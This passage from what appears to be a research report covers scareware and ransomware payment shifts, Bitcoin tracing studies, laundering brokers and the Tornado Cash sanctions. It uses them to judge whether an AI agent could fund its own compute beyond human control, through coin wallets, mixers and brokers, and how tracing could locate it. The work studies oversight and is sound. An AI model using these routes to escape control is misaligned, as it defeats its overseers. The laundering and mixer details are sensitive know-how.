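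Within weeks, several of the largest scareware programs had stopped operating or warned their partners that they might not be paid. Krebs on Security (2011), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, published a notice of 2 July in which BestAV's operators told partners that significant sums were stuck in banks or in processing. The next day, the site reported figures from the security company McAfee in *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011). The number of McAfee's customers dealing with fake antivirus software had fallen by more than 60% since late May.

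Two other companies saw similar declines. Enigma Software reported a 60% fall in new incidents since June, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011). Kaspersky Lab's count fell from 50,000–60,000 attacks a day in June to 10,000. A security company can count only the programs that its software recognises on its customers' computers, but all three companies' software is unlikely to have stopped recognising them at the same time.

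The decline and the trouble with card payments are both well established, but it is less clear how much of the decline the payment trouble caused. Police had also taken the gang's computers, and American Banker's *Fake antivirus scams on the decline* mentions better filtering by search engines, which scareware sellers used to find victims. McAfee's figure also starts in late May, about a month before the arrest, so some of the decline may have come before it. As far as published accounts show, Visa and Mastercard did not order a general ban on scareware that summer, and a processor that the sellers relied on got into trouble with the police for another reason.

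The sellers were soon back. In August, Enigma's chief executive, Alvin Estevez, had said that scareware makers "shrivel up and go away" when victims cannot pay them. In December he told a trade magazine that they had been very active since September and were growing fast, though infections were still below their earlier level. He explained in Infosecurity's *Scareware is back to spook, swindle users, warns Enigma* (2011) that the sellers had found other companies to process their cards, which is the first thing they are known to have done after losing card processing.

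### Vouchers and police ransomware

Another fraud was spreading through Europe in the same year. A program locked the victim's computer and displayed a message, apparently from the national police, that accused the victim of a crime and demanded a fine of €50 to €150. Software that blocks access to a computer or its files until the victim pays is called ransomware. Victims had to pay with a prepaid voucher instead of a card. They bought the voucher, sold under the names Ukash and paysafecard, at a kiosk or petrol station and typed its code into the locked screen.

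Vouchers suited the criminals because victims could not reverse the payment and the police could hardly trace it. A voucher could change hands many times with no record until someone spent it. But underground exchanges paid the criminals only 40% to 50% of a code's face value and resold it for about 90%, according to Sancho (2012) in *Police Ransomware Update*.

Ransomware criminals could lose nearly half their revenue in converting payments and still make a large profit. Europol's *Police Ransomware Threat Assessment* (2014) describes a campaign that infected 25,000 computers in two days. About 3% of the victims paid, for a total of €70,000, of which the criminals kept around €40,000. Levchenko and colleagues give a price of roughly $200 per thousand for access to infected Western computers, so 25,000 of them would have cost about $5,000. The agent in the earlier example, which spends $100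 a day on compute, would have to earn $175 a day to survive the same loss.

### Did the scareware sellers become extortionists?

Police ransomware grew while scareware shrank, which suggests, but does not prove, that the same people had lost their card processing and moved to vouchers. The security company Trend Micro drew this conclusion at the time. In *Dwindling FAKEAV Business Spurs Ransomware Infections in Europe*, it called the spread of ransomware a by-product of the trouble in the scareware business, though it prefaced the claim with "We believe".

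Sancho, who worked for Trend Micro, suspected that the same developers were behind both scareware and the ransomware, because the ransomware sometimes displayed a fake security warning much like those of scareware when it could not identify a victim's country. But he called the idea that one fraud was replacing the other a guess, and he warned that infection counts are a poor guide to how much money either fraud made. The idea looks better supported than it is because other sources repeat it from Trend Micro. Computerwoche's *Ransom trojans spreading beyond Russian heartland* reports it as Trend Micro's explanation, and Europol cites a Trend Micro paper when it says that scareware developers were behind some of the ransomware.

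The dates do not fit well either. Europol dates the spread of voucher-paid police ransomware in Europe to the beginning of 2011, some months before the raids and the arrest in June. Ransomware had been common in Russia since 2005 or 2006 and had not depended on cards. Some victims there paid by text message or by calling a premium-rate telephone number.

Dodi Glenn of the security company ThreatTrack thought that scareware was declining partly because fraudsters had found ransomware more effective, so causation may also have run in the other direction. His company counted about 225 scareware programs in 2011, the most in five years, and fewer than 150 in 2012. *Cyber-Criminals May Be Switching to More Aggressive Scareware Scams* (Lemos, 2013) reports these figures but describes the evidence for a rise in ransomware as mainly anecdotal.

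Extortionists have a simpler reason to avoid cards, even if a bank is willing to serve them, because their victims can dispute the charges. Many scareware victims believed they had bought a real product, and fewer than 10% of the buyers in Stone-Gross and colleagues' data asked for their money back. Ransom victims know they were extorted, and they can ask the card company to reverse the charge once the computer works again. A seller whose customers nearly all did this would lose its merchant account in days. The difficulty of getting card processing may still have helped some criminals decide to switch to extortion, but it isn't needed to explain why they took vouchers afterwards.

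### CryptoLocker and Bitcoin

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, encrypted victims' files and demanded about $300 for the key. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) reports that the first versions accepted Bitcoin, MoneyPak, Ukash, paysafecard and cashU. Later versions accepted only Bitcoin, except that Americans could still use MoneyPak at a higher price, according to *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023).

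The criminals behind CryptoLocker moved from vouchers to Bitcoin more than two years after the scareware sellers lost their card processing, even though nobody had cut them off from vouchers. They charged more for payment by MoneyPak, which suggests a commercial motive. If criminals get half the face value of a voucher but nearly all the value of a bitcoin, they will prefer bitcoin and charge more for vouchers. Voucher companies were also learning to recognise codes that passed through the underground exchanges, and were cancelling those codes. Bitcoin payments were as irreversible as vouchers, and no company could cancel them.

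Bitcoin also made ransom collection easier to automate. A criminal with thousands of voucher codes had to check and resell them, usually through specialised launderers. With Bitcoin, a program could give each victim a separate address and watch the public ledger for the payment. None of the studies shows how much this mattered to CryptoLocker's operators, but it would have mattered more as the number of victims grew.

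The change also created a problem for the criminals, because few victims owned any Bitcoin. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) repeats a common view that the difficulty of getting bitcoins was the only thing limiting the criminals' income. In 2017, a significant but shrinking number of ransomware authors still accepted vouchers as well. The criminals also now had coins to sell, and many later used an exchange called BTC-e.

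Another possible explanation is the closure of Liberty Reserve, a company that issued its own digital currency and rarely checked who its customers were. US authorities closed it in May 2013, four months before CryptoLocker appeared. Europol reports that it was believed to have helped launder $6 billion. The closure gave criminals a good reason to prefer a currency with no company behind it, and some may have acted on it. The timing is suggestive, but little else supports the connection. Criminals had mostly used Liberty Reserve to pay each other and launder money, while their victims paid with vouchers. Similar currencies, such as WebMoney and Perfect Money, also stayed open.

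### The Farmer's Market and Silk Road

Online drug markets took a separate path to Bitcoin. The Farmer's Market sold drugs for years before Silk Road existed, first by e-mail and later through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. US prosecutors announced charges against eight men in April 2012 and counted more than 5,000 orders worth about $1 million between 2007 and 2009. Customers paid with PayPal, Western Union, cash, and two small digital currencies, Pecunix and I-Golder.

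Silk Road opened in early 2011 and took only Bitcoin. The site was new, so it had no card processing to lose. In a journal that prosecutors produced at his trial, its founder, Ross Ulbricht, wrote that he wanted to create a website where people could buy anything anonymously and leave no trail back to them. Bitcoin suited that aim better than PayPal. It also let the site hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived and take its commission automatically, without needing an account with a payment company.

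Silk Road opened before the scareware collapse, more than a year before the arrests at The Farmer's Market, and two years before the end of Liberty Reserve, so none of these events could have led Ulbricht to choose Bitcoin, as some versions of the popular story claim. The long-standing exclusion of drug dealers from ordinary banking could still have encouraged him, since no bank would knowingly have given a drug market a merchant account and he needed some other method from the start. However, The Farmer's Market faced the same exclusion and managed for years with PayPal and Western Union, so the change by 2011 was that Bitcoin was available.

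Of these trades, only the booters are known to have moved to Bitcoin because they lost a payment service. Pirated software sellers tried Bitcoin without success, scareware sellers went back to cards, and the ransomware groups and Silk Road chose Bitcoin for reasons that would have applied anyway. This is partly good news for controlling AI agents, because closing one payment route did not reliably send sellers to another that worked as well. But the trades best suited to cryptocurrency adopted it without first losing another payment service, which is less encouraging.

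### Criminals as buyers

In all of these cases, the authorities and card networks were trying to stop a seller, but an agent that rents a server is a buyer. The sellers needed payments from thousands of ordinary people, most of whom had cards and few of whom had bitcoins, so losing card payments hurt them badly. A buyer who already has coins needs only one seller willing to take them. The poor sales of the Bitcoin-only booter are therefore evidence of how reluctant people were to obtain bitcoins in 2015, but they provide very little evidence about an agent that keeps all its money in a wallet.

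There is less evidence about how the same criminals paid for what they bought. Scareware businesses took cards from their victims but were already paying their distributors in WebMoney before the events of 2011. Europol describes virtual currencies as the preferred way to pay for services in underground markets. Booter operators' largest expense was renting powerful servers, at around $300 to $500 a month for a dedicated machine, but Karami and colleagues did not record how the operators paid. Levchenko and colleagues found that spammers could replace a web host far more easily than a bank. However, a cheap server for a web page is very different from the processors that a large AI model needs, and their study does not show how easily a customer could replace those.

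The cut-offs bear more directly on how an agent earns money. A self-funding agent has to sell something, and to accept cards it needs a merchant account, or a person or company that has one. Anyone could then make a test purchase, learn which bank handles the agent's payments, and complain. The pharmacies were vulnerable to complaints because they sold counterfeit goods, which the card networks' rules already forbade. An agent that sold honest translations would give brand owners no reason to complain, so a network that wanted to cut it off would first need a rule against unsponsored agents.

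## Tracing studies of where criminal cryptocurrency is cashed out

Kirill Levchenko and Damon McCoy, who had identified spammers' banks by buying from spammers' shops, soon helped apply a similar method to Bitcoin. For Bitcoin they did not need a card issuer's records, because the ledger is public. The difficulty is working out which addresses belong to criminals, which belong to exchanges, and how much money moves from the criminals' addresses to the exchanges'.

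### Grouping, labelling and following coins

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole, Levchenko, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) set out the method. A Bitcoin user can have any number of addresses, so the researchers first grouped addresses that seemed to have the same owner. A single payment can draw on coins at several addresses, but the payer has to sign with the private key of each one, so addresses that pay together almost certainly have the same owner. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, one person controls all three, even though A and C never appear together.

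Change provides another clue. Coins received in one payment must be spent all at once, like a banknote. If the payer owes less, the remainder comes back as change, often to a new address that the wallet software creates. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore assumed that if only one of the addresses receiving money in a payment was new to the ledger, it was the payer's change address.

Researchers can name the owner of a group of addresses only after identifying at least one address in it. The researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet companies, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses the services used. This let them label 1,070 addresses by hand, and they used the grouping rules to extend the labels to more than 1.8 million.

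Suppose a thief has 1 coin at address A, 2 at B and 1.5 at C. He pays 2.5 coins from A and B to address X, and half a coin comes back as change to a new address, D. He then pays 2 coins from C and D to address Y. The joint payment links A and B, the change links D to both of them, and the payment from C and D adds C to the group. A researcher has also deposited a little money at an exchange, which gave her address Z for the deposit. If the exchange later spends coins from Y and Z together, Y must belong to the exchange too.

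The researcher now knows that 2 of the thief's 4.5 coins, or 44%, went to that exchange. The other 2.5 went to X, which nobody has labelled. X could belong to another exchange, a private buyer or the thief himself.

Tracing normally ends at the exchange, because it mixes its customers' coins and pays withdrawals from the pool. Only the exchange's records show whose account received the deposit, so the police have to ask for them.

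A few errors can wrongly group a large number of addresses. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested their change rule by checking whether supposedly single-use addresses later received more money, and at first 13% did. They reduced this to 0.17% by allowing for a popular gambling site and waiting a week before labelling an address. The remaining errors still joined the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and several other businesses into a single "owner" with 1.6 million addresses, so the researchers had to tighten the rule again.

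Grouping addresses by joint payments is safer, but it fails for coinjoins, transactions in which several people deliberately combine their payments. It also misses addresses that never pay together. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) cites a test on about 37,000 wallets with known addresses, in which the method found 69% of a wallet's addresses on average. The method works only on ledgers like Bitcoin's. On Ethereum and TRON, where most stablecoins circulate, an ordinary payment comes from one address, so tracing companies have to look for other signs of common ownership.

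### The case for exchanges as the weak point

Meiklejohn and colleagues traced the coins from seven thefts, and in six of them they saw some of the coins reach exchanges. The amounts were often small. They traced to exchanges 25% of the bitcoins stolen from the trading site Bitcoinica in May 2012 (4,588 of 18,547), 12% of those stolen from the gambling site Betcoin, and 3% of those stolen from the exchange Bitfloor. In the seventh case, a thief who had infected people's computers had not moved 2,857 of his 3,257 bitcoins.

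When only a small share of stolen money reaches exchanges that know their customers, investigators can still identify a thief from a single deposit, but they cannot stop the rest of the money there. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the study is better evidence for a panopticon than for a chokepoint, although Meiklejohn and colleagues called exchanges "chokepoints".

Their reason was that nobody could buy or sell bitcoins on a large scale without an exchange. Websites that matched individual buyers and sellers did too little business to absorb thousands of stolen bitcoins, and so did mixers. Of the four mixing services the researchers tried, one stole their money and another twice sent their own coins back to them, which suggests it had no other customers.

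This argument depends on the size of the sum. A bitcoin cost about $100 in the spring of 2013, so an agent with a server bill of $100 a day would have had to sell about one bitcoin a day to pay it in dollars. A matching site too small for the Bitfloor thief to use could have handled that easily.

### Ransomware and BTC-e

Ransomware suits tracing because the criminals have to give each victim an address to pay. In *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018) traced the money from victims' bitcoin purchases to the operators' outgoing payments. They started with 25 addresses that real victims had been told to pay. They also infected their own machines with Cerber and Locky, two widespread ransomware programs, collected 60 ransom addresses and paid 0.001 bitcoin to each. The operators combined these small payments with real ransoms, which revealed other addresses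 they controlled. Any one of the 28 payments to Locky would have been enough to find its whole group of 7,093 addresses.

Some of the money that entered these groups was not ransom, so the researchers counted only payments that matched a known ransom demand or that the operators later moved in the same way as known ransoms. This gave usable figures for five ransomware programs, which took in $16.3 million from 19,750 likely victims over 22 months. The researchers consider this a low estimate because they probably missed some of the operators' addresses.

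Many victims bought their bitcoins from exchanges just before they paid. Known exchanges supplied 37% to 52% of the money that entered each of the five groups. Two South Korean exchanges that required a Korean telephone number supplied 34% of Cerber's ransoms, or $2.6 million. Some victims therefore needed an on-ramp to pay, in addition to the off-ramp the criminals needed.

BTC-e, an exchange run from Russia, received $3.2 million from the operators of the Locky ransomware, 41% of the money that left their addresses. It was also the largest known destination for money from CryptoDefense, but that program had taken in only about $70,000. Huang and colleagues write that ransomware operators strongly preferred BTC-e, but most of their evidence comes from Locky. Cerber earned slightly more than Locky and sent 7% of its money to a mixer, where the researchers lost track of it. They also could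 not tell whether operators sold the coins they sent to exchanges or kept them there.

Huang and colleagues took their labels from Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing tools and employed one of the co-authors. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues used public labels and open-source software instead, and studied 35 ransomware programs. They counted at least $12.8 million in ransoms from 2013 to mid-2017. To find where the money went, they looked for addresses that had received coins from at least two of the same program's addresses. They found 2,077 but could label only 163. Exchanges controlled 86 of those, gambling sites 47 and mixers 12.

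Exchanges therefore made up 53% of the labelled addresses but only 4% of the whole set, which also included the operators' own collecting points. These percentages count addresses, so they don't measure how much money went to each kind of business. A claim such as "most ransoms go to exchanges" can depend heavily on how the unlabelled addresses are treated.

Both teams estimated that about $7.8 million entered Locky's addresses. They had identified the same 7,093 addresses, so any mistake in that group would affect both estimates, and their agreement would not reveal it. For CryptoLocker, Huang and colleagues estimated $2.0 million, while Paquet-Clouston and colleagues estimated $520,000. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues attribute the gap to one extra starting address in the other team's data, which brought in 3,489 more addresses. When Huang and colleagues counted only payments that looked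 like ransoms, their figure fell to $667,000.

### How much still goes to exchanges

Most later figures come from tracing companies. In a January 2026 chapter that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The company's estimates of how much goes to exchanges cover different things in different years, so they do not form a single series. The figures for direct transfers appear in Coinspeaker's *Chainalysis Flags $75B in Illicit Crypto as Governments Eye Strategic Reserves*, the figure for 2023 in Intelligent Fin.tech's *Chainalysis research reveals cryptocriminals laundered US$22.2billion in 2023*, and the ransomware figure in Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

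| Period | Share going to exchanges | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 40% | Illicit funds, direct transfers only |
| 2023 | 62% | Funds leaving illicit wallets |
| 2024 | 39% | Ransomware funds |
| 2025 | 15% | Illicit funds, direct transfers only |

The fall from 40% to 15% is the best evidence that criminals are turning away from exchanges, but it counts only direct transfers and so misses coins that a thief first moves to another of his own wallets. Another Chainalysis analysis, reported by Unchained, included such indirect transfers and found that about half of illicit funds ended up at exchanges. For ransomware, the 39% in 2024 was slightly above the 2020 to 2024 average of 37%.

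Coinspeaker gives two explanations for the fall in direct transfers. One is that criminals now send more coins through mixers and through bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another. Those coins may still reach an exchange afterwards. The other is that criminals increasingly save and spend cryptocurrency without changing it into fiat money. The second explanation would matter much more for AI agents, because it would mean people who want to avoid exchanges can already find enough sellers who take coins. The published shares don't show how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

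The dollar amount has also held up better than the share. Exchanges received about $7 billion in illicit funds in the first half of 2025, a pace that would match the yearly average of $14 billion since 2020.

A few exchanges receive most of the criminal cryptocurrency that is cashed out. According to Fintech News Switzerland, five of the 915 exchange services that received illicit funds in 2022 took 67.9% of the total, up from 56.7% the year before. Intelligent Fin.tech puts the share of the top five off-ramps at 72% in 2023. The largest exchanges also handle much of the legitimate trade, so their share of criminal money partly reflects their size. Even so, the concentration helps regulators, who can supervise five companies far more easily than hundreds.

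BitKE reports that 109 exchange deposit addresses each received more than $10 million in illicit funds in 2023, compared with 40 in 2022. The average amount received by such addresses fell from about $50 million to $31 million. Chainalysis suggests that criminals may have spread their deposits across more addresses to lose less if an exchange froze one.

### Why the totals disagree

The *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) from TRM Labs, Chainalysis's main competitor, puts illicit cryptocurrency at $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. TRM counts money that criminals and sanctioned organisations receive and leaves out the laundering that follows, so its total measures something different from the $82 billion.

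Much of TRM's total depends on what counts as illicit. Sanctioned entities and jurisdictions received $93 billion, including $72 billion in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble. TRM cautions that not all of this was sanctions evasion. Nearly half of the year's total comes from counting every A7A5 payment as illicit. When a government sanctions a large company, payments to it enter the total even if its customers behave as before.

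The two companies also disagree on the share of cryptocurrency volume that was illicit in 2024, which TRM puts at 1.3% and Chainalysis at 0.14%. Their estimates of the amount of illicit money are much closer, at $64.5 billion and $40.9 billion. The percentages differ mostly because the companies divide by different totals, which work out to about $5 trillion for TRM and $29 trillion for Chainalysis. Levin (2025), a co-founder of Chainalysis, gave the 0.14% figure to a US Senate committee and described it as a lower bound.

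Totals for recent years tend to grow as the companies label more addresses. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later. An apparent fall in the latest year may therefore disappear.

Late labels can also distort the share that goes to exchanges. Exchanges are easy to label because anyone can open an account and make a test deposit, while an informal broker may use a new wallet every few weeks. In the example of the thief with 4.5 coins, the exchange received all of the money that the researcher could label. If she later learns that X belongs to a broker, the exchange's share drops from 100% to 44%, although the thief has done nothing new. Late labels could also explain some of the apparent move from exchanges to brokers. Nobody outside the companies can check how much, and Chainalysis declined to explain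 its method in detail, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

Paquet-Clouston and colleagues warned that companies selling security products have reasons to exaggerate or understate the problem. Exchanges can also use the figures selectively. Binance cited Chainalysis data to say that it had cut its "direct exposure" to illicit funds by at least 96% since early 2023, and claimed the lowest exposure of seven large exchanges. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats* reports that TRM's head of policy replied that TRM's analysis did not include comparisons with other exchanges. Direct exposure, like direct transfers, leaves out coins that pass through another wallet before reaching the exchange.

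The figures omit some crime. Chainalysis generally leaves out the proceeds of ordinary drug dealing, because these payments look like legitimate ones on the ledger. TRM leaves out money that criminals earned in fiat currency and converted later. Tracing usually starts with a victim, an arrest or a sanctions list. An AI agent that earned coins through honest work and spent them on servers would give investigators none of these, so the totals would not include such agents, however many there were.

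### After an exchange or marketplace closes

US authorities had closed BTC-e and arrested its operator by the time Huang and colleagues published their study. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Paquet-Clouston and colleagues measured where Locky's operators or anyone else went next. Ransomware groups kept using exchanges, sending them an average of 37% of their funds between 2020 and 2024. That figure covers different groups and uses different labels from the 41% for Locky, so their similarity doesn't show that the closure had no effect. If the authorities obtained BTC-e's customer records, they could have linked Locky's deposits to bank accounts, which closing the exchange alone would not have allowed.

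TRM describes the exchange Grinex as a rebrand of Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions. The United States and its allies have since sanctioned large parts of the surrounding network. Between 2024 and 2025, the money moving between sanctioned entities and centralized exchanges fell by nearly 30%, while the money moving between sanctioned entities and decentralized services or businesses with weak or no identity checks rose by more than 200%. TRM thinks better screening by mainstream exchanges was one reason.

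These changes cover all sanctioned entities, so they don't isolate the effect of closing Garantex. The percentages are also hard to compare without the starting amounts. If sanctioned entities had moved $10 billion through mainstream exchanges and $1 billion through the alternatives, the exchanges' 30% fall would have been $3 billion and the alternatives' 200% rise would have been $2 billion. If the starting amounts had been equal, the alternatives would have gained far more than the exchanges lost.

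Huione Guarantee, owned by the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, was a marketplace rather than an exchange. Sellers of money laundering and other services advertised on it, and it held customers' payments until a deal was complete. Chainalysis estimated that Huione and its sellers had handled more than $70 billion since 2021. In 2025 FinCEN named Huione Group a primary money laundering concern, and Telegram, the messaging service where the marketplace operated, removed some of the marketplace's accounts.

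Chainalysis reports that the sellers carried on without interruption on other platforms, where most of them had already been advertising. They could change marketplaces easily, whereas the spam merchants had found it slow and expensive to change banks. TRM says that Huione Group received $39.6 billion in 2025. That total includes the months before the measures took effect, so it can't show how much they reduced the business.

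### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, mostly within 20 minutes. Two tracing companies attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group. The tracing companies' employees could watch the coins move from the first minutes, so the case tests how much tracing can achieve when the starting point is known.

The issuers of the two largest stablecoins froze about $1.8 billion of the stolen funds within 40 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reports that the thieves also exchanged some of their other coins for stablecoins and deposited these in lending and trading programs on the TRON blockchain. They did this even though an issuer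 could still freeze the stablecoins there.

Elliptic, another tracing company, followed the money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions in the first few days. It found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 22 November Elliptic had counted $2.85 billion frozen, $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the thieves, and $149 million in bitcoin sent to coinjoins. Even if these amounts don't overlap, about $1.1 billion of Elliptic's $6.43 billion total is in some other category.

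About two-thirds of the money that nobody had frozen was therefore still in the thieves' wallets after three and a half weeks. The thieves may have had trouble finding buyers for billions of dollars' worth of coins that every exchange was watching for, or they may have been waiting, as the Betcoin thief did for 11 months. In either case, tracing showed the authorities where the coins were but did not let them take the coins back.

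### Do brokers replace exchanges?

Chinese-language laundering networks are the main candidates to replace exchanges. They consist of brokers, recruiters, gambling businesses and swapping services that find customers mostly through Telegram. Chainalysis identified 1,799 of their wallets active in 2025 and estimates that they received $16.1 billion, about 20% of the cryptocurrency laundered that year.

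TRM's figure is over $103 billion, up from $123 million in 2020. The US Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* quotes TRM and Chainalysis as if their findings were similar, but TRM's figure is more than six times Chainalysis's. TRM includes marketplaces that hold customers' payments, such as Huione's, and Chainalysis leaves them out. That must explain some of the gap, though it is unclear how much.

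Chainalysis also says that inflows to these networks have grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than inflows to centralized exchanges, but networks that started from almost nothing could grow that fast and still be small. It is more useful to compare the $16.1 billion they received in 2025 with the roughly $14 billion in illicit funds that reaches exchanges each year. If both estimates are about right, the networks now take in as much criminal money as the exchanges do. Some of that money may be counted more than once, though, because brokers pass coins to each other and then on to exchanges.

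A broker can sometimes cash out a criminal's cryptocurrency without using an exchange. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, told Chainalysis that the networks grew out of China's limits on taking money abroad. Wealthy people there want to move their savings out of the country, and criminals elsewhere have money to launder. A broker who matches the two can give the coins to the saver and ordinary money to the criminal.

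Other brokers completely depend on exchanges. Some recruit people who rent out their accounts at banks or mainstream exchanges. Chainalysis followed coins from these brokers to exchange accounts that were probably in the recruits' names, where someone could sell the coins for fiat money. TRM likewise finds that the networks reach the ordinary financial system through brokers, hired account holders and casinos. A separate *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), which covers only Ethereum and TRON, concludes that crime on those blockchains still depended on centralized exchanges despite a growing variety of other services.

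The brokers have therefore replaced exchanges for some deals. For others, they recruit someone to use the exchange on the criminal's behalf, so the exchange's identity check identifies the recruit instead of the criminal. If the police arrest the recruit or the exchange closes the account, the broker has to find another person willing to take the risk.

This protection costs money. Some services openly sell stolen coins at 10% to 20% below the normal rate, to compensate buyers for the risk of prosecution or seizure. That discount is much smaller than the loss on early ransomware gangs' voucher codes, which lost more than half their value. An agent that had to accept the same 10% to 20% discount on all its income would need to earn between $111 and $125 to cover $100 of costs, though honestly earned coins should sell for more than stolen ones.

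Tracing could also help find an agent that pays for compute directly in coins. An investigator could buy something from the agent, learn one of its addresses and follow its payments to the company that rents it a server. If that company deposits the coins at an exchange, the exchange's records could lead the police to the machine the agent runs on.

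## The sanctions on Tornado Cash and what they changed

A mixer breaks the trail that tracing companies follow. Many mixers are businesses, so the police can close them. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts, mostly on Ethereum. Since 2020 nobody, including the people who wrote them, has been able to change them or turn them off. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. The sanctions could work only by changing the behaviour of its users and of the companies that dealt with them or processed their transactions. Authorities would have a similar problem with an AI agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet.

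### How Tornado Cash hides who paid whom

Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, explain the design using the example of Alice, who has paid Bob from her Ethereum address. Bob can now look up every other transaction involving that address. Alice could move her coins to a new address, but the ledger would show the transfer. Tornado Cash lets her put the coins into a shared pool and withdraw them to a new address, with no ledger entry connecting the deposit to the withdrawal.

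Everyone who uses a particular pool deposits the same amount, such as 1 ether, Ethereum's own coin. If the amounts varied, someone who deposited 7.3 ether and later withdrew 7.3 ether would be easy to spot.

Before she deposits, Alice's computer picks two large random numbers, k and r, which together make up her secret note. It puts them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The result,

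C = H₁(k, r),

goes on the ledger with her deposit, and the contract adds it to a list. Everyone can see C, but only Alice knows the numbers that produced it.

To withdraw, she sends the contract a new address and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a piece of data that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she knows a k and an r that produce one of the entries on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry. She also sends a second number,

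φ = H₂(k),

which the contract records. If she tried to withdraw the same deposit twice, the same φ would appear again and the contract would refuse. Nobody can match φ to C without knowing k.

The operator of a custodial mixer takes users' coins and sends out others, so the operator knows who paid whom and can keep a record of it or steal the coins. Tornado Cash's users have to trust only its code and mathematics. Its proof system was set up with secret random numbers from 1,114 people, and nobody can use those numbers to forge a proof as long as at least one contributor deleted theirs.

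### A crowd of 5 and a crowd of 500

The pool hides Alice only among its other depositors. If five people have each made one deposit and someone then withdraws to a new address, an observer has a 20% chance of guessing which deposit the money came from. With 500 deposits, the chance is 0.2%.

A large pool also protects people better when other users are careless. Nadler and Schär found that a significant number of people withdrew to the same address they had deposited from, which lets an observer rule out their deposits as the source of other withdrawals. If 60% of deposits are ruled out, an observer has a 50% chance of guessing correctly among the two left in the pool of five, but a 0.5% chance among the 200 left in the pool of 500.

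Tornado Cash gives less protection to someone moving a lot of money. A thief with 10,000 ether who uses the 100-ether pool has to make 100 deposits. If the pool contains 500 deposits in total, one withdrawal in five is his, and an exchange might reasonably treat every withdrawal as suspect. An agent that spends $100 a day on compute would be far less conspicuous. At the early December 2026 price of about $1,500, a single ether would cover about two weeks of that spending.

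Anyone can see on the ledger that a wallet received money from the Tornado Cash mixer, and can refuse to deal with that wallet.

By the end of August 2022, users had made 164,975 deposits into Tornado Cash worth almost $8.6 billion, with 76% of the money going into the 100-ether pool. Tether's and Circle's stablecoins, which the issuers can freeze, made up only about $1.8 million. The Treasury said that criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion, which would be over four-fifths of all deposits. That figure is so close to the total that it probably includes much lawful use. Nadler and Schär cite tracing companies' estimates that almost 30% of the money, or about $2.6 billion, was illicit.

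### From sanctions to delisting

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash's website and contract addresses to its list of blocked persons and property. This made it illegal for Americans and anyone in the United States to use Tornado Cash. OFAC had listed custodial mixers before, but never a program that held coins without an operator.

A month later, six Ethereum users sued. OFAC's powers cover property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the users argued that a program nobody owns is not property. On 17 August 2023, a federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury. He treated Tornado Cash as an association of its founders, its developers and the holders of TORN, a token used to vote on how the project is run. He treated the contracts as property in which that association had an interest.

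The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this on 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that a contract cannot be owned if nobody can alter it, control it or keep others from using it. The judges left it to Congress to update the sanctions law, which dates from 1977. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, and in April the Texas court barred the department from enforcing the designation.

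The appeal covered only contracts that nobody can change, so it would not cover a stablecoin contract that lets its issuer freeze coins or a decentralized exchange whose founders can still rewrite its code.

### Arresting developers and operators

The criminal cases against the mixer's developers continued after the delisting. Dutch police had arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. US prosecutors charged another, Roman Storm, on 23 August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. In March 2026 prosecutors told the court they wanted to retry him on both.

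FinCEN's 2019 guidance, as Nadler and Schär summarise it, treats people who provide an anonymising service as money transmitters, but not people who only provide software. Storm did some of each, because Tornado Cash's contracts ran by themselves, but he and the other founders also ran a website that made them easy to use.

The contracts kept working after the arrests. A custodial mixer is easier to stop because its operator holds the customers' coins and may have records of who paid whom. Roman Sterlingov ran one called Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

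Samourai Wallet falls between the two because it never held its users' coins but relied on a server to match people who wanted to combine their payments in a coinjoin. In April 2024, US authorities seized its servers and arrested its two founders, who later pleaded guilty. Although users controlled their own coins, the service stopped because it needed a machine that somebody ran, as an AI agent does.

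### Use fell by 72%

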